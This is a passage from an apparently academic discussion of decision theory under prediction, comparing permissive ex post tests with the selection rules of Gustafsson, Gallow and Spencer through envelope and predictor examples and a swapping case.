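Both options pass, although not pressing the second button passes only through a tie. Under Gustafsson's rule, she compares $10 with $12 and doesn't press the second button, so she abandons the only plan she could have accepted at the start. A permissive theory lets her carry it out. Schwarz proves that whenever a plan passes at the outset, the rest of it still passes after the agent has done the earlier parts. But the example doesn't count against every selection rule. Pressing the second button passes by 10 and not pressing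 it passes by 0, so an agent who compares margins would also carry out the plan.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects to rules based on margins because they conflict with the platitude that you may always choose an option you know to be your best. Suppose the agent knows that she will choose Down and that the forecast is correct. She then knows that Down will give her 9 and that Up would give her 5, but Gallow's rule still forbids Down. Similarly, Gustafsson's rule forbids Up, even when the agent knows that she will choose Up and that it will give her 6, while Down would give her 1.

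In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow accepts that his rule violates the platitude but replies that Spencer's theory does too. Gallow reports that Spencer held, in an earlier paper, that an option is required if it is better by the agent's current probabilities and would still be better if she chose it. That rule requires Up in this problem when p starts above 4/9 and Down when p starts below it, so Spencer is less permissive than Weatherson's grouping suggests.

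In Gallow's example, Casey chooses between two envelopes. A predictor put $1 in the first if she predicted that he would take it; otherwise she put a much larger sum, say $1,000, in the second. Casey is certain that she was right, and he is 99.9% confident that he will take the first. Gallow thinks that if Casey does take the first, and his evidence is good enough, he can know in advance that he will, and so know that the first envelope contains more. Yet by his current probabilities the first envelope has an expected value of $0.999 and the second $1, so both Spencer's rule and orthodox causal decision theory require him to take the second. Gallow concludes that we should give up the platitude. A person can rationally buy insurance she knows she won't need, because knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error.

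A fully permissive theory based on the ex post test does better in this example. Once Casey has chosen the first envelope, he is certain that the second is empty, so the first passes. But if he is only 99.9% confident that the predictor was right, the first envelope scores $0.999 after he chooses it and the second scores $1, so the first fails even if he knows that it contains more. The platitude therefore gives the permissive theory an advantage only when the agent is certain, or nearly certain, of the forecast.

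### Waste and small improvements

A simpler case shows that permissiveness is wasteful better than the table with 6, 5, 1 and 9 does, because the selection rules agree about which option is worse in the simpler case but disagree in the table. A predictor put $1 in the first of two envelopes if he forecast that the agent would take it, and $50 in the second if he forecast that she would take that one. He is right 99% of the time. After choosing the first, she values it at $0.99 and the second at $0.50, so the first passes. The second passes easily. A permissive theory therefore lets her take the $1 envelope.

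If the second sum were $1,000, the first envelope would fail, since a 1% chance of $1,000 is worth $10. With a predictor of accuracy r, the smaller sum passes only if the larger is at most r/(1 − r) times as big, which is 99 times at 99% accuracy. Taking $1 instead of $1 million passes only if the predictor errs less than once in a million choices.

An agent who takes the dollar can say that the other envelope was almost certainly empty, much as a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem says that the million was never there. But the two-boxer can add that taking one box would have been irrational. The agent with the dollar can't say this about choosing the $50 envelope, because she could have chosen it and stood by that choice just as firmly. Anyone who considers her choice permissible has to accept that it can be rational even if she has no reason to prefer it to the alternative.

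A second objection concerns what "both permitted" means. If two options are permitted because they are equally good, a small improvement to one should make it the only permitted option, but that doesn't happen here. Down still passes if both payoffs for Up increase by 0.01, because after choosing Down the agent expects close to 9 from Down and close to 5.01 from Up. With a perfect predictor, Down would still pass even if both payoffs for Up increased by 3.99.

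Philosophers have noticed the same pattern in choices between very different goods, such as two careers, where a slightly higher salary in one may not settle the choice. They often explain it by saying that the goods are hard to compare. That explanation doesn't work when every payoff is an amount of money, but a permissive theorist can say instead that the agent has two clear rankings that disagree, and that a small improvement reverses neither. Up is better by about 5 on the probabilities she would have after choosing Up, and Down is better by about 4 on those she would have after choosing Down.

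Even so, she can lose by it. Suppose she starts with an improved Up, which pays 9.99 if the predictor forecast Up and 8.99 if he forecast Down. She may swap it for Down, and later swap Down for the ordinary Up. The predictor always forecasts correctly whether she will end with Down or a version of Up. If she intends to end with Down, the first swap passes, because Down pays 9 and the improved Up pays 8.99 when he has forecast Down. If she then changes her mind, the second swap passes too, because the ordinary Up pays 6 and Down pays 1 when he has forecast Up. She ends with 6, but would have had 9.99 if she had kept the improved Up.

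Schwarz's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies to plans that pass at the start, and a plan to make both swaps would have failed. She could avoid the loss by refusing any swap that completes a plan she would have rejected at the start. But then whether she may choose the ordinary Up would depend on an option she has already given up, and the ex post test depends only on the options she still has.
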